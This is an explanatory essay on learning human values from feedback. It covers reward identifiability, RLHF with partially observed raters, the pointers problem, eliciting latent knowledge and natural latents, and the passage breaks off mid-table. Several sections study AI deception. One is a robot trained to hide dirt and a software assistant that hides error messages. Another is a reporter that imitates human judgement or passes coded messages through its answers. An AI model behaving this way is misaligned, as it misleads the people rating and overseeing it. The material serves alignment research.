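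The result depends on raters making mistakes. Let an untouched room be worth 0, a half-clean room 1 and a clean room 2. A rater who never made mistakes would rank the three rooms the same way if the half-clean room were worth 1.9. But the difference matters when a robot must choose between a method that always leaves the room half clean and one that is equally likely to clean it or do nothing. The gamble is worth 1 on average, which equals the value of the half-clean room in the first case but is far below it in the second. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters make more mistakes when the gap in value is smaller, so their mistakes reveal how strong a preference is. They choose the clean room over the half-clean one 73% of the time if the gap is 1 point, but only 52% if it is 0.1. If raters make mistakes at the same rate whatever the gap, their mistakes don't reveal its size. Skalse and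 colleagues warn that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

Demonstrations leave more about values undetermined. Suppose strong suction cleans a rug 80% of the time and tears it 20% of the time. A reward of 1 for a clean rug and −4 for a torn one averages zero, and so does a reward of −1 for a clean rug and 4 for a torn one. A learner that watches how often the owner uses strong suction can discover only the average. In another house, where the rugs are old and tear 80% of the time, the averages become −3 and 3, so the owner should avoid strong suction under the first reward but use it under the second. Comparisons of clean and torn rugs would show which reward is right. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever a new environment behaves differently from the old one, a reward learned from such demonstrations could take any value.

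### Values and ways of deciding

All these results assume that the learner knows how people turn values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They call a person's way of deciding a planner. It takes a reward function $R$ and produces a policy, so that $\pi = p(R)$. The learner sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$. For a rater who always picks the scrubbed room, many pairs fit:

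| What the rater values | How the rater decides |
|---|---|
| Clean rooms | Picks the better option |
| Dirty rooms | Picks the worse option |
| Nothing | Picks scrubbed rooms out of fixed habit |
| The act of picking scrubbed rooms | Takes the largest immediate reward |

Every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the policy perfectly, so further observation cannot help. Watching the person in more environments would not help either, although it could resolve the uncertainty about the rugs.

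Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity $K$ of an object by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Take any pair $(p,R)$ that fits the behaviour. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so the policy needs at most a slightly longer program than the pair. The fixed-habit pair $(p_\pi, 0)$, which stores the policy and values nothing, needs at most a slightly longer program than the policy. Together,

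$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. The fixed-habit pair is therefore among the simplest of all, whatever the person really values. A preference for simplicity also cannot tell a person from their opposite. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely alters the length of the program.

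The constants are small only in a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a contrived one in which the right pair has the shortest program. The claim that the right pair is much more complex than the simplest ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by arguing that an accurate account of human error would have to include a lot of detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are errors, and one person's view can change with the order of the questions.

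Suppose a rater judging a cleaning robot approves a photograph of a room with dirt under the rug. The rater may want clean rooms and have made a mistake, or may want good-looking photographs and have made none. Standard RLHF adopts the second reading. This ambiguity causes harm because both readings are plausible, whereas no designer would seriously suppose that raters love dirt and always choose badly.

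### Three replies

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning values. People often agree when they judge each other's aims and errors, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation. A designer could build similar assumptions into the learner. Even a weak assumption, such as that people choose better options more often than worse ones, rules out the explanation that someone loves dirt but consistently chooses cleanliness.

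It is hard to find assumptions about how people judge that are both true and strong enough to be useful. Suppose a rater watches two clips. In one, the robot idles in a spotless room. In the other, it starts in a filthy room and cleans as fast as it can. If cleanliness earns reward at every moment, the idle robot collects more, so a learner that expects raters to add up rewards will infer from a preference for the busy robot that the rater likes filth. But the rater may be judging how far each robot fell short of the best it could have done from its starting point. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which this shortfall predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), assuming that people judge by the shortfall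 also makes rewards easier to identify.

A rater's standards may also change from one hour to the next, for example as the rater tires. The usual method treats disagreement as noise around a fixed preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that preference datasets rarely record the rater's state or what the rater saw earlier, so this assumption is hard to check afterwards.

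Another reply is to combine several kinds of feedback. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two sources settles something the other leaves open, the two together leave less open than either alone. In the rugs example, comparisons of outcomes settle what demonstrations leave open. But in a single environment most sources seem to leave similar things open, and data from several environments may help more. None of this answers Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because a planner can account for any behaviour, including a person's sincere statement that they like clean rooms.

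In an assistance game, a robot tries to maximise the person's reward without knowing what it is. It can treat the person's actions as evidence, ask questions and act cautiously while it is unsure. Suppose the robot gives a 50% chance that the rater cares about dirt under the rug. Removing the dirt gains 2 points if they do, and the time spent loses half a point either way, so the robot gains half a point on average. A robot trained in the standard way would have no such reason to lift the rug. But if the assisting robot gave equal weight to a rater who loves hidden dirt, the possible gain and loss would cancel, leaving only the half point lost to time. The robot also still needs a model of how people act. Lang and colleagues, who describe RLHF as a special case of this setting, note that a wrong model of human choice can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward, and that a learner cannot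 work out both that model and the person's values without further assumptions.

### Dirt under the rug

Now suppose that the rater wants clean rooms and chooses exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, but sees only a photograph. Putting the dirt in the bin has a true value of 4 points. Sweeping it under the rug has a true value of −1, because the dirt will get trodden in. Sweeping it under the rug also saves time, which the robot spends arranging the cushions, and the rater values that at 1 point. The robot could also bin the dirt and then prop up the rug for the photograph to show that nothing is under it, but this creases the rug and so has a true value of only 3.

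When the floor looks bare and the rug lies flat, the rater thinks there is a probability $h$ that dirt is under the rug. The rater does not suspect that neat cushions might mean a neglected floor. The rater therefore values a flat rug at $4(1-h) - h = 4 - 5h$, plus 1 if the cushions are neat.

| What the robot does | True value | Apparent value, $h = 0.1$ | Apparent value, $h = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
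| Bins the dirt | 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Hides the dirt and arranges the cushions | 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bins the dirt and props up the rug | 3 | 3 | 3 |

RLHF rewards the robot for how good the result looks to the rater, so the robot hides the dirt if the rater is trusting. If $h$ is above 0.4, it props up the rug every time. It never simply puts the dirt in the bin, even though that is what the rater wants most.

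Lang and colleagues call hiding the dirt deceptive inflation, in which the policy raises its apparent value while making the rater overestimate it more. Propping up the rug is overjustification, in which the policy sacrifices true value to stop the rater underestimating it. They prove that if each state of the world always produces the same observation, any policy that is best by apparent value but not by true value must do at least one of these, compared with a truly best policy that does not also maximise apparent value. This can happen without the robot intending to deceive anyone, because training only has to find a policy that scores well.

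Their software assistant hides error messages because its user is too trusting. In a related example, the user is too suspicious, and the assistant produces long logs that the user dislikes. Changing the rater's level of trust can therefore replace one failure with another. A rater who knew the robot's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it would avoid the problem, but would also have little need for photographs.

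### Modelling what the rater believes

If the developer knew $h$, could the learner correct for it? Write $a$ for the value of binned dirt and $b$ for the value of dirt under the rug, leaving out the cushions and counting a room with dirt in plain view as 0. With $h = 0.1$, unlimited comparisons reveal that

$$0.9a + 0.1b = 3.5.$$

The true values, $a = 4$ and $b = -1$, satisfy this equation. So do $a = 3$ and $b = 8$, but a robot that adopted those values would deliberately hide dirt. Even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs is not enough to identify the true values, because the rater gives both outcomes the same score whenever the photographs match.

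Lang and colleagues state the general rule. Let $G$ list the true returns of all possible courses of events, and let $\mathbf{B}$ be the matrix that turns them into expected returns, given the rater's beliefs about each observation. A candidate $\tilde G$ fits the feedback perfectly if and only if

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad \mathbf{B}G' = 0,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is itself the return of some possible reward function. They call the set of all such $G'$ the ambiguity. In the example, it consists of every change that adds some amount to $a$ and takes nine times as much from $b$.

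A suspicious-looking photograph can remove the ambiguity. Suppose some photographs show a lump in the rug, which doesn't bother the rater in itself but makes them think there is dirt underneath with probability one half. The scores for these photographs give $0.5a + 0.5b = 1.5$, and the two equations have only one solution, $a = 4$ and $b = -1$. The learner has now learned how much the rater dislikes hidden dirt, even though the rater has never seen any.

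The developer would need to know the rater's suspicions quite accurately. If a lump really raised the probability only to 0.4, the photographs would score 2, and a learner that assumed 0.5 would infer that $a = 3.875$ and $b = 0.125$. It would still rank binning far above hiding, but would wrongly treat hidden dirt as slightly better than dirt in plain view. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return if there is no ambiguity to begin with. But the errors can grow quickly if the rater is almost equally suspicious of the two photographs.

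Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulated cases. Standard RLHF failed in all four, and a learner that knew the simulated rater's beliefs found the best policy in three. Ambiguity remained in the case where that learner failed and in one where it succeeded, and they attributed that success to luck.

Real people do not hold a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré work with lists of features instead, and ask when feedback on some observations determines the value of everything else. It does if the true features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the features that people believe they see in the observations. The value of the outcome is then the same weighted sum of their feedback. In the rug example, the features of binned dirt equal 1.25 times those people see in the flat-rug photograph minus 0.25 times those they see in the lumpy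 one, so its value is $1.25 \times 3.5 - 0.25 \times 1.5 = 4$.

In one example, an evaluator judges pieces of code on four features, including whether the code has a security flaw. The evaluator sees four pieces and misses the only flaw. No rating then depends on how much the evaluator dislikes flaws, so a reward function that favours flaws fits the ratings perfectly. Adding a piece of code in which the evaluator notices the flaw fixes the problem, even though they still miss the other one. But the learner has to know which flaws the evaluator noticed, which may be about as hard as finding the flaws.

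It would also have to know which features people use. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by allowing a larger model whose features can differ from the person's, as long as it can express every combination of values and feedback that the person's model can. If the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the larger model, any reward in it that fits the feedback gives the right values. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI system. The larger model has at least as much ambiguity as the person's model, so it may need more varied feedback.

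Part of the situation is hidden from the learner too. If a reward model receives only the latest photograph of a rug, it has no record that the rater found dirt under that rug last week and has been suspicious since. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) therefore treats people's beliefs and goals as hidden states and bases the reward on what can be inferred about them from the whole history.

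### The pointers problem

So far, the learner has had a name for everything the rater cares about. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) is about what happens if it has no such names.

Wentworth observes that people care about things they will never see, such as the happiness of strangers. These are latent variables in a person's model of the world, and more data would not necessarily determine them, because a stranger's smile may be forced.

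The next premise is that people care about the actual values of these variables, not their own estimates of them. Someone who wants a clean room would not settle for falsely believing that it is clean. But people's behaviour depends only on their estimates, and it provides no evidence of how much they value things their choices cannot affect.

Finally, the variables belong to the person's model and may correspond to nothing in the world or in the AI's model. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do to help.

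In symbols, let $Z$ be the latent variables in the person's model $M_H$, and let $U(Z)$ be how much the person values them. The person picks the action $a$ with the highest expected value, $\mathbb{E}_{M_H}[U(Z) \mid a]$. An AI has its own model $M_A$ with different variables $W$. If it borrows the person's formula, it also borrows the person's mistakes. A robot that helps an owner who has never heard of bacteria would wipe every worktop with the same dirty cloth. It could instead use its own model to predict what the person will observe, $X$, and how pleased they will then be:

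$$\mathbb{E}_{M_A}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{M_H}[U(Z) \mid X]\;\big|\;a\,\big].$$

That is apparent value again, and the dirt goes under the rug. What the person wants is closer to

$$\mathbb{E}_{M_A}\big[\,U(f(W))\;\big|\;a\,\big],$$

where $f$ translates the AI's variables into the person's. The pointers problem is to find $f$, and to say what would make one translation correct and another wrong.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the fact that some variables match nothing real to the worry that values in general are undefined. People who stop believing in ghosts usually still know what they value, because most of it never depended on ghosts. People also have expectations about how they would revise their views, and an AI could learn these too. The ghost problem is serious mainly for someone whose whole morality rests on ghosts and who would not trust their own first reaction to learning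 that ghosts don't exist.

A review published with Wentworth's post describes the person as a learner who considers many hypotheses about the world, rather than someone with one fixed model. If each hypothesis comes with a map back to the basic terms in which the person's values make sense, those values remain defined whichever hypothesis turns out to be true. But the map is part of the hypothesis, so this reply explains what a solution would look like without showing how an AI could find the map.

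Wentworth also gives a reason for optimism. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree helps to predict others. Even an AI with a very different model might recognise the pattern because it is useful for prediction. Dirt, unlike ghosts, is probably a pattern of this kind.

### Asking the AI what it represents

An AI that predicts its sensor readings well may already represent facts that its raters can't see. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train such an AI to report those facts. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible series of actions, and searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture. To predict that picture, the AI must in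 some way represent the tampering.

One proposal is to add a reporter, a part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. People train it on easy cases, where they are sure of the answers, and hope that it will also answer hard questions truthfully. For the cleaning robot, the easy cases might be rooms where someone has looked under the rug.

At least two reporters would do perfectly in training. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. For example, if the predictor stores the amount of dirt at every point in the room, the translator adds up the amounts under the rug and answers "yes" if the total is large enough. A human simulator uses only the predicted photographs and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that answer. The two agree whenever people judge correctly, but differ when dirt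 is hidden too well for anyone to notice. In that case, a developer who relied on the simulator would again be rewarding the robot for hiding dirt.

Mistakes in the training answers favour the simulator. If people are wrong about 1 room in 100, a perfect simulator matches every answer, while a perfect translator matches only 99%. Even without mistakes, the two reporters would match the answers equally well, just as all three goals fit the robot's ratings.

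The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano, Cotra and Xu did this work, ran a contest for training methods that would favour the translator. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. One idea was to reward a reporter for giving different answers in situations that look identical on camera. A translator would do this, since its answer depends on whether there is dirt under the rug. But a reporter that picked at random among the situations a person would think possible would also do this.

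Another group of proposals relied on continuity. In one example, a thief raises a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, a little faster each time, until it moves too fast for the camera to catch. The translator keeps reporting the theft, while the simulator suddenly changes its answer, and training could penalise such sudden changes. However, if the predictor stores its information as something like sentences, adding the word "not" changes its internal state slightly but greatly changes what that state represents. The penalty could then fall on the translator.

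Several proposals involved training the reporter to be useful to a second AI, on the theory that true answers carry the most useful information. But a reporter could pass information in code through its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon.

These counterexamples are deliberately pessimistic. The Alignment Research Center looks for methods that work in the worst case, so it rejects a proposal if it can conceive of one way the proposal could fail. It awarded prizes to some proposals because counterexamples to them required further pessimistic assumptions. The contest therefore shows that none of these methods is guaranteed to work, but it does not show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

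When ARC announced the original report, it said the core difficulty was learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This mapping is the function $f$ from the pointers problem. A direct translator would provide it, at least for the questions people think to ask.

### Keeping a goal when the concepts change

A translation that works today may fail after the AI improves its model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to states of its current model. For example, the goal might be to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and the goal would then no longer determine which states are good.

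De Blanc rejects defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, even though these do not change with the model, because designers care about the world and not the readings. With such a goal, the cleaning robot would pursue good photographs.

De Blanc instead looks for a function $\phi$ that assigns each state of the new model to states of the old one, with probabilities where the match is uncertain. The agent then values a new state by the old states that correspond to it. To choose $\phi$, together with a function $\phi^{-1}$ in the other direction, the method tries to make each model a good simulation of the other. Write $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ for the effects of action $x$ in the old and new models, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ for the sensor readings they predict. The aim is that

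$$T_1^x \approx \phi^{-1}\, T_0^x\, \phi, \qquad A_1 \approx A_0\, \phi,$$

and the same in reverse, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence measuring the total error. In other words, translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting in the new model.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent first believes the corridor has four positions, then learns it has five. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found several solutions. The best matched the old ends to the new ends and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner ones. The agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

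The same method could misclassify dirt hidden under a rug. Suppose the robot's first model has two states, "clean" and "dirty", and its designer assigned a value of 1 to "clean". The robot then learns that dirt can lie under the rug, where the camera does not see it. If its model includes no action that lifts the rug, the hidden dirt produces the same readings as a clean room, so the best match for the new state is "clean". If the robot can lift the rug, "clean" wrongly predicts what happens next, while "dirty" wrongly predicts the current photograph. The method then chooses between them by adding up prediction errors, although the designer would immediately have called the room dirty.

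De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and warns that the computation is impractical for large models. The method worked in the corridor partly because the two models are nearly identical. A robot's model of a house may have much less in common with its owner's model. A search for the best translation would then return an answer even if no good translation exists.

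## When one mind's concepts can be translated into another's

De Blanc's method always returns some translation between two models, good or bad. Wentworth has looked for conditions under which a good translation must exist, even between minds with very different models. These conditions depend on patterns in the part of the world that both minds predict.

### Information that matters far away

Most details of a thing make no difference to anything far from it. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth points out that summarising a mass of atoms as "a tree" discards the exact positions of its molecules and cells but keeps enough information to predict roughly where its shade will fall. Temperature is a similar summary for a gas that has reached equilibrium in a closed container. Collisions scramble the details so thoroughly that measuring the molecules in one corner tells you almost nothing about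 those in the opposite corner except how hot they are.

Wentworth's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* (2020) turns this into a definition. Let $X$ be one part of the world and $Y$ everything far from it. A function $f$ is a good summary of $X$ if

$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X)),$$

so that someone who knows $f(X)$ would predict $Y$ no better by learning the rest of $X$. When a person types "4+3" into a computer, for instance, the answer on the screen depends on the two numbers. The exact voltages matter only within a few microns of the circuit that adds them. Planning needs a stricter condition, because the summary must then also predict what happens far away when someone changes $X$.

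Summaries like this can omit details that matter. A reader of Wentworth's post gave the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in the neighbouring row. Nobody could predict those flips from the stored numbers alone. An agent that searches hard for ways to raise its score might find similar effects that the summary misses.

*Abstractions as Redundant Information* argues that defining abstractions as information repeated in many places is equivalent to defining them as information relevant at a distance. Its example is a turning gear, whose overall speed can be worked out from any piece of it. Once that speed is known, the rattling of one piece gives no information about the rattling of a distant piece.

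### Two agents with the same predictions

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) turn the idea into a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob. Both predict a pair of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and they agree on the probability of every combination of values. But their models explain the observations with different latent variables, $\Lambda_A$ for Alice and $\Lambda_B$ for Bob. The theorem uses two conditions.

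The first is mediation. A variable $\Lambda$ mediates between the observations if it explains all the dependence between them:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The other is redundancy, which requires each observation to determine the variable by itself:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated chunks of gas, since either chunk gives a precise estimate of it and the chunks are nearly independent once the temperature is known.

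The main result is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. If $\Lambda$ is a mediator, the two observations are independent given its value, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. If $\Lambda'$ is redundant, both functions equal $\Lambda'$. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they are constant, so $\Lambda'$ has just one possible value for each value of $\Lambda$.

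Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latent variables mediate between the observations, since such variables are meant to explain why the observations are correlated. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

If Alice's variable is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it. For the converse, Bob could use all of $X_1$ as his latent variable. This is a mediator because, once $X_1$ is known, looking at it again reveals nothing more about $X_2$. Alice's guarantee covers this case only if $X_1$ alone determines her variable. Bob could also use $X_2$, so $X_2$ alone must determine it too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

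### One shared bit

Suppose the cleaning robot either cleans a whole room or does nothing, with equal probability. One photograph shows the left half of the floor and a cushion, which is upright or fallen. Another shows the right half of the floor and a lamp, which is on or off. The cushion and the lamp behave like separate coin tosses. The photographs share one bit of information, the state of the floor. This bit is a natural latent because either photograph reveals it and, once you know it, the cushion gives no information about the lamp.

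Bob's variable might have four values, one for each possible left-hand photograph. Two of these values go with a clean floor and two with a dirty one, so Bob's variable determines Alice's. If they swapped variables, Bob would know only the state of the floor, and Alice's information about the cushion could not be translated into his variable.

Now let the robot's work be less reliable, so that the right half of the floor differs from the left half 10% of the time. Alice uses the state of the left half as her variable. It still mediates, but the right-hand photograph no longer settles it. Information theory measures the remaining uncertainty by the conditional entropy $H(\Lambda \mid X_2)$, the average number of bits that someone who knows $X_2$ still needs in order to learn $\Lambda$. Here it is

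$$-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47.$$

The mediation error is the average number of bits of information that each observation still gives about the other when $\Lambda$ is known.

| Do the halves match? | Variable | Mediation error | Unknown from left photograph | Unknown from right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | State of the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always | Everything in the left photograph | 0 | 0 | 1 |
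| Always | None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% of the time | State of the left half | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 90% of the time | None | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |

The theorem survives such errors. If $\Lambda$ mediates with error $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$, and the two observations leave $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ bits of $\Lambda'$ unknown, then

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \;\le\; I(\Lambda'; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + \epsilon_1 \;\le\; I(X_2; X_1 \mid \Lambda) + \epsilon_2 + \epsilon_1 \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{med}} + \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2,$$

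where $I$ is the information that two variables give about each other. The first step holds because $X_1$ leaves only $\epsilon_1$ bits of $\Lambda'$ unknown. In the second, $X_2$ nearly determines $\Lambda'$, so $\Lambda'$ can give at most $\epsilon_2$ bits more about $X_1$ than $X_2$ does. Wentworth and Lorell state the bound as the mediation error plus twice the larger redundancy error.

For the unreliable robot, Bob's variable leaves at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, and exactly that much if Bob uses the right-hand photograph. This is a poor translation of a one-bit concept, but Alice could not do much better with a different concept. A comment on *Redux* (Lorell, 2026), written by the AI model Claude Opus 5, shows that for two copies of a bit like these, any variable that isn't constant has redundancy errors adding up to at least 0.47 bits. Using no variable at all gives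 an error of 0.53 bits, which is hardly worse.

More data can make the concept translatable. Suppose Alice's variable is whether the robot cleaned the room, and each spot on the floor gives the wrong impression 10% of the time, independently of the others. Seeing one spot leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the robot cleaned, while seeing five leaves about 0.04. If each photograph shows five spots, any mediator leaves at most 0.09 bits of uncertainty, so the best guess is wrong less than 5% of the time.

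For the same reason, Wentworth and Lorell advise grouping many small observations into a few large ones. In their example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Seeing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first.

### Observations with no natural latent

Suppose the robot leaves its bucket in the kitchen, the bathroom or a cupboard, each a third of the time. One photograph shows the kitchen and the other shows the bathroom. The photographs are dependent because the bucket can't be in both rooms. Alice explains this with the variable "the bucket is in the kitchen", and Bob uses "the bucket is in the bathroom". Both variables mediate between the photographs, and both agents make the same predictions. But if Bob knows only that the bucket is not in the bathroom, it is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the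 cupboard, so he can't work out the value of Alice's variable. The same is true in reverse, so neither agent can translate the other's concept.

These photographs have no natural latent for Alice to switch to. Any fact that each photograph reveals on its own must be the same whether the bucket is in the cupboard or the kitchen, since the bathroom looks the same in both cases. It must also be the same whether the bucket is in the cupboard or the bathroom, since the kitchen looks the same. A fact that meets both conditions is the same wherever the bucket is, so it explains nothing about the photographs.

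The bucket's location is not a natural concept when each photograph shows only one room, even though it seems an obvious one for the two agents to share. A photograph of an empty room does not show where the bucket is. The location would be natural if each photograph showed the whole house, so whether a concept is natural depends on how the agents divide the world into observations. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on a division.

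Redundancy also looks too strict for many everyday quantities. A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the example of a temperature that affects both whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. Given the temperature, the mirror and the skin are nearly independent. Once you have seen the mirror, the skin tells you almost nothing more about the temperature, but neither reveals the exact temperature. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a stochastic natural latent, as opposed to the deterministic kind in the theorem. If both signals change at about the same temperature, whether the temperature is past that point is approximately a deterministic natural latent.

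In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that a good stochastic latent always comes with a good deterministic one, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a fatal flaw in it. A year later, Lorell used language models to produce a computer-checked proof that for any stochastic latent, some deterministic one has a total error at most 1,771 times as large. Contributors have since lowered the factor to 96 and shown that it must be at least 1.948. A factor of 96 is still large. If two observations share one bit of information, using no latent at all gives an error of only one bit, so the result is useful only when the stochastic error is below about 0.01 bits.

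### What the guarantee gives alignment

If a person's concept is a natural latent, the AI's latent variables determine it, even if no single variable in the AI resembles it. This would prove that the translation $f$ in the pointers problem exists for that concept. If only the AI's concept is a natural latent, the person's variables determine the AI's concept. That would help people understand the AI, but the person's concept might have no counterpart in the AI.

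The person's concept therefore has to be natural, and it is much harder to tell whether human values are natural than whether temperature is. In the example of dirt under the rug, the two observations could be what a person would see on lifting the left corner and on lifting the right. If any dirt always spreads under the whole rug, its presence is a natural latent. The presence of a single crumb near one corner isn't natural over these observations, because the crumb leaves no trace at the other corner. The theorem can apply even if nobody lifts the rug, because it concerns the probabilities that the two models give to what someone would find there. It can therefore cover facts that the rater never checks, which is where feedback failed.

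The person and the AI must also make the same predictions about these observations. An owner who has never heard of bacteria makes no predictions about what a microscope would show on a worktop, so the theorem gives no guarantee about bacteria.

Close agreement between two agents' predictions is not always enough to make their concepts translatable. *Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) shows that the predictions can be close, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while the agents' natural latents contain very different information.

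Suppose two memory cards each hold a million random-looking bits. A person is almost certain that the cards are copies, an AI is almost certain that they are unrelated, and each gives the other's theory a probability of $2^{-50}$. Their predictions diverge by about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny for data of this size. But for the person, the shared contents are an almost perfect natural latent of a million bits, while for the AI the cards have practically nothing in common.

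One look at both cards would settle this disagreement, so the example is less worrying for familiar things that both parties observe many times. It can also be reasonable to change one's concepts after a small but decisive piece of evidence, as when a single experiment overturns a theory. The danger is greater in unfamiliar situations that neither party has observed yet, and strong optimisation tends to lead to such situations.

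Optimisation causes problems even when the predictions match exactly, because the approximate theorem bounds only the average uncertainty. If the AI's variables determine whether a room is clean except in 1 room out of 1,000, where they are no better than a coin toss, the average uncertainty is only 0.001 bits. But a robot rewarded for the translated concept might seek out the rooms where the variables are uninformative.

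People also have to find the translation themselves. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. In the first photograph example, suppose Bob's four values appear as the numbers 0 to 3. Two of them mean "clean", but the theorem doesn't identify which two. Someone has to match the numbers to rooms whose state they know, and a rater who can be wrong about the rooms might match them to rooms that only look clean.

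The guarantee is also weaker than it appears, because Bob's variable may be the raw photograph. An AI that stored every photograph would satisfy the theorem without recognising a clean floor. "Determines" means only that a function exists, and that function may be very hard to compute. Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect better in practice. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, meaning that every other mediator contains its information. A system that has to predict one observation from another, and can pass only limited information between them, should therefore tend to represent the natural latent. This argument about how learning works is informal and is not part of the proof.

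### Organising many concepts

A single variable shared by two observations is a simple case, but people use concepts at many scales. For example, some facts about a house apply to the whole building, and others apply to one floor or one room. In his theory of condensation (2025), Sam Eisenstat studies when two minds will divide up such information in the same way.

Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, whatever the visitor asks.

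In the original photograph example, the questions are "What does the left photograph show?" and "What does the right one show?" One notebook could hold the state of the floor and carry both tags, while the cushion and the lamp each have their own notebooks. Answering about the left photograph then takes 2 bits and answering about both takes 3, which is the best any arrangement can do. If each photograph had a separate notebook, the state of the floor would appear twice and answering both questions would take 4 bits. If one notebook held everything, answering about the left photograph alone would take 3.

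Eisenstat proves that any two arrangements that come close enough to the minimum for every set of questions must contain approximately the same concepts. The proof matches groups of notebooks, where each group contains one notebook and every notebook that has all of its tags plus at least one more. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of this result.

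Reaching the minimum everywhere again requires redundancy, because each answer must by itself determine the contents of every notebook tagged with both its question and at least one other question. No arrangement can do this in the bucket example. Separate notebooks for the kitchen and the bathroom take 1.84 bits to answer both questions, when 1.58 would be enough. A shared notebook recording where the bucket is would achieve 1.58, but answering a question about the kitchen alone would then take more bits than necessary. Demski notes that the theory also ignores the computation needed to get an answer from the notebooks, and that the rule about fetching every tagged notebook is hard to justify except by the results it makes possible.

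In some systems, one mind's concepts may correspond to another's only in small groups. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, considers a random walk, a path that moves one step up or down at random at each moment. One model might describe the path by its position at certain times, and another at different times. Neither set of times is the correct one. But a few positions from one model roughly determine each position in the other, so translation is possible, though not one position at a time.

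The theory gives no procedure for finding a good arrangement. In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner (2026) used the theory's score to compare methods of extracting features from small language models, including GPT-2 small. The best method depended on the data. One that looks for rarely active features scored best on the openings of children's stories, but one that looks for broad directions of variation scored better when the model had to remember which of 50 words came first. Under Eisenstat's theorem, two arrangements with good scores should contain the same concepts, but Kirchner did not test this.

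## Whether learning systems arrive at the same concepts

Even if any two good enough arrangements of concepts must match, trained networks may not have good ones. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that capable systems will tend to have them. It combines three claims, any of which could be false even if the other two are true.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The world permits compact summaries | Predicting distant things usually takes nearly all the details of what is nearby |
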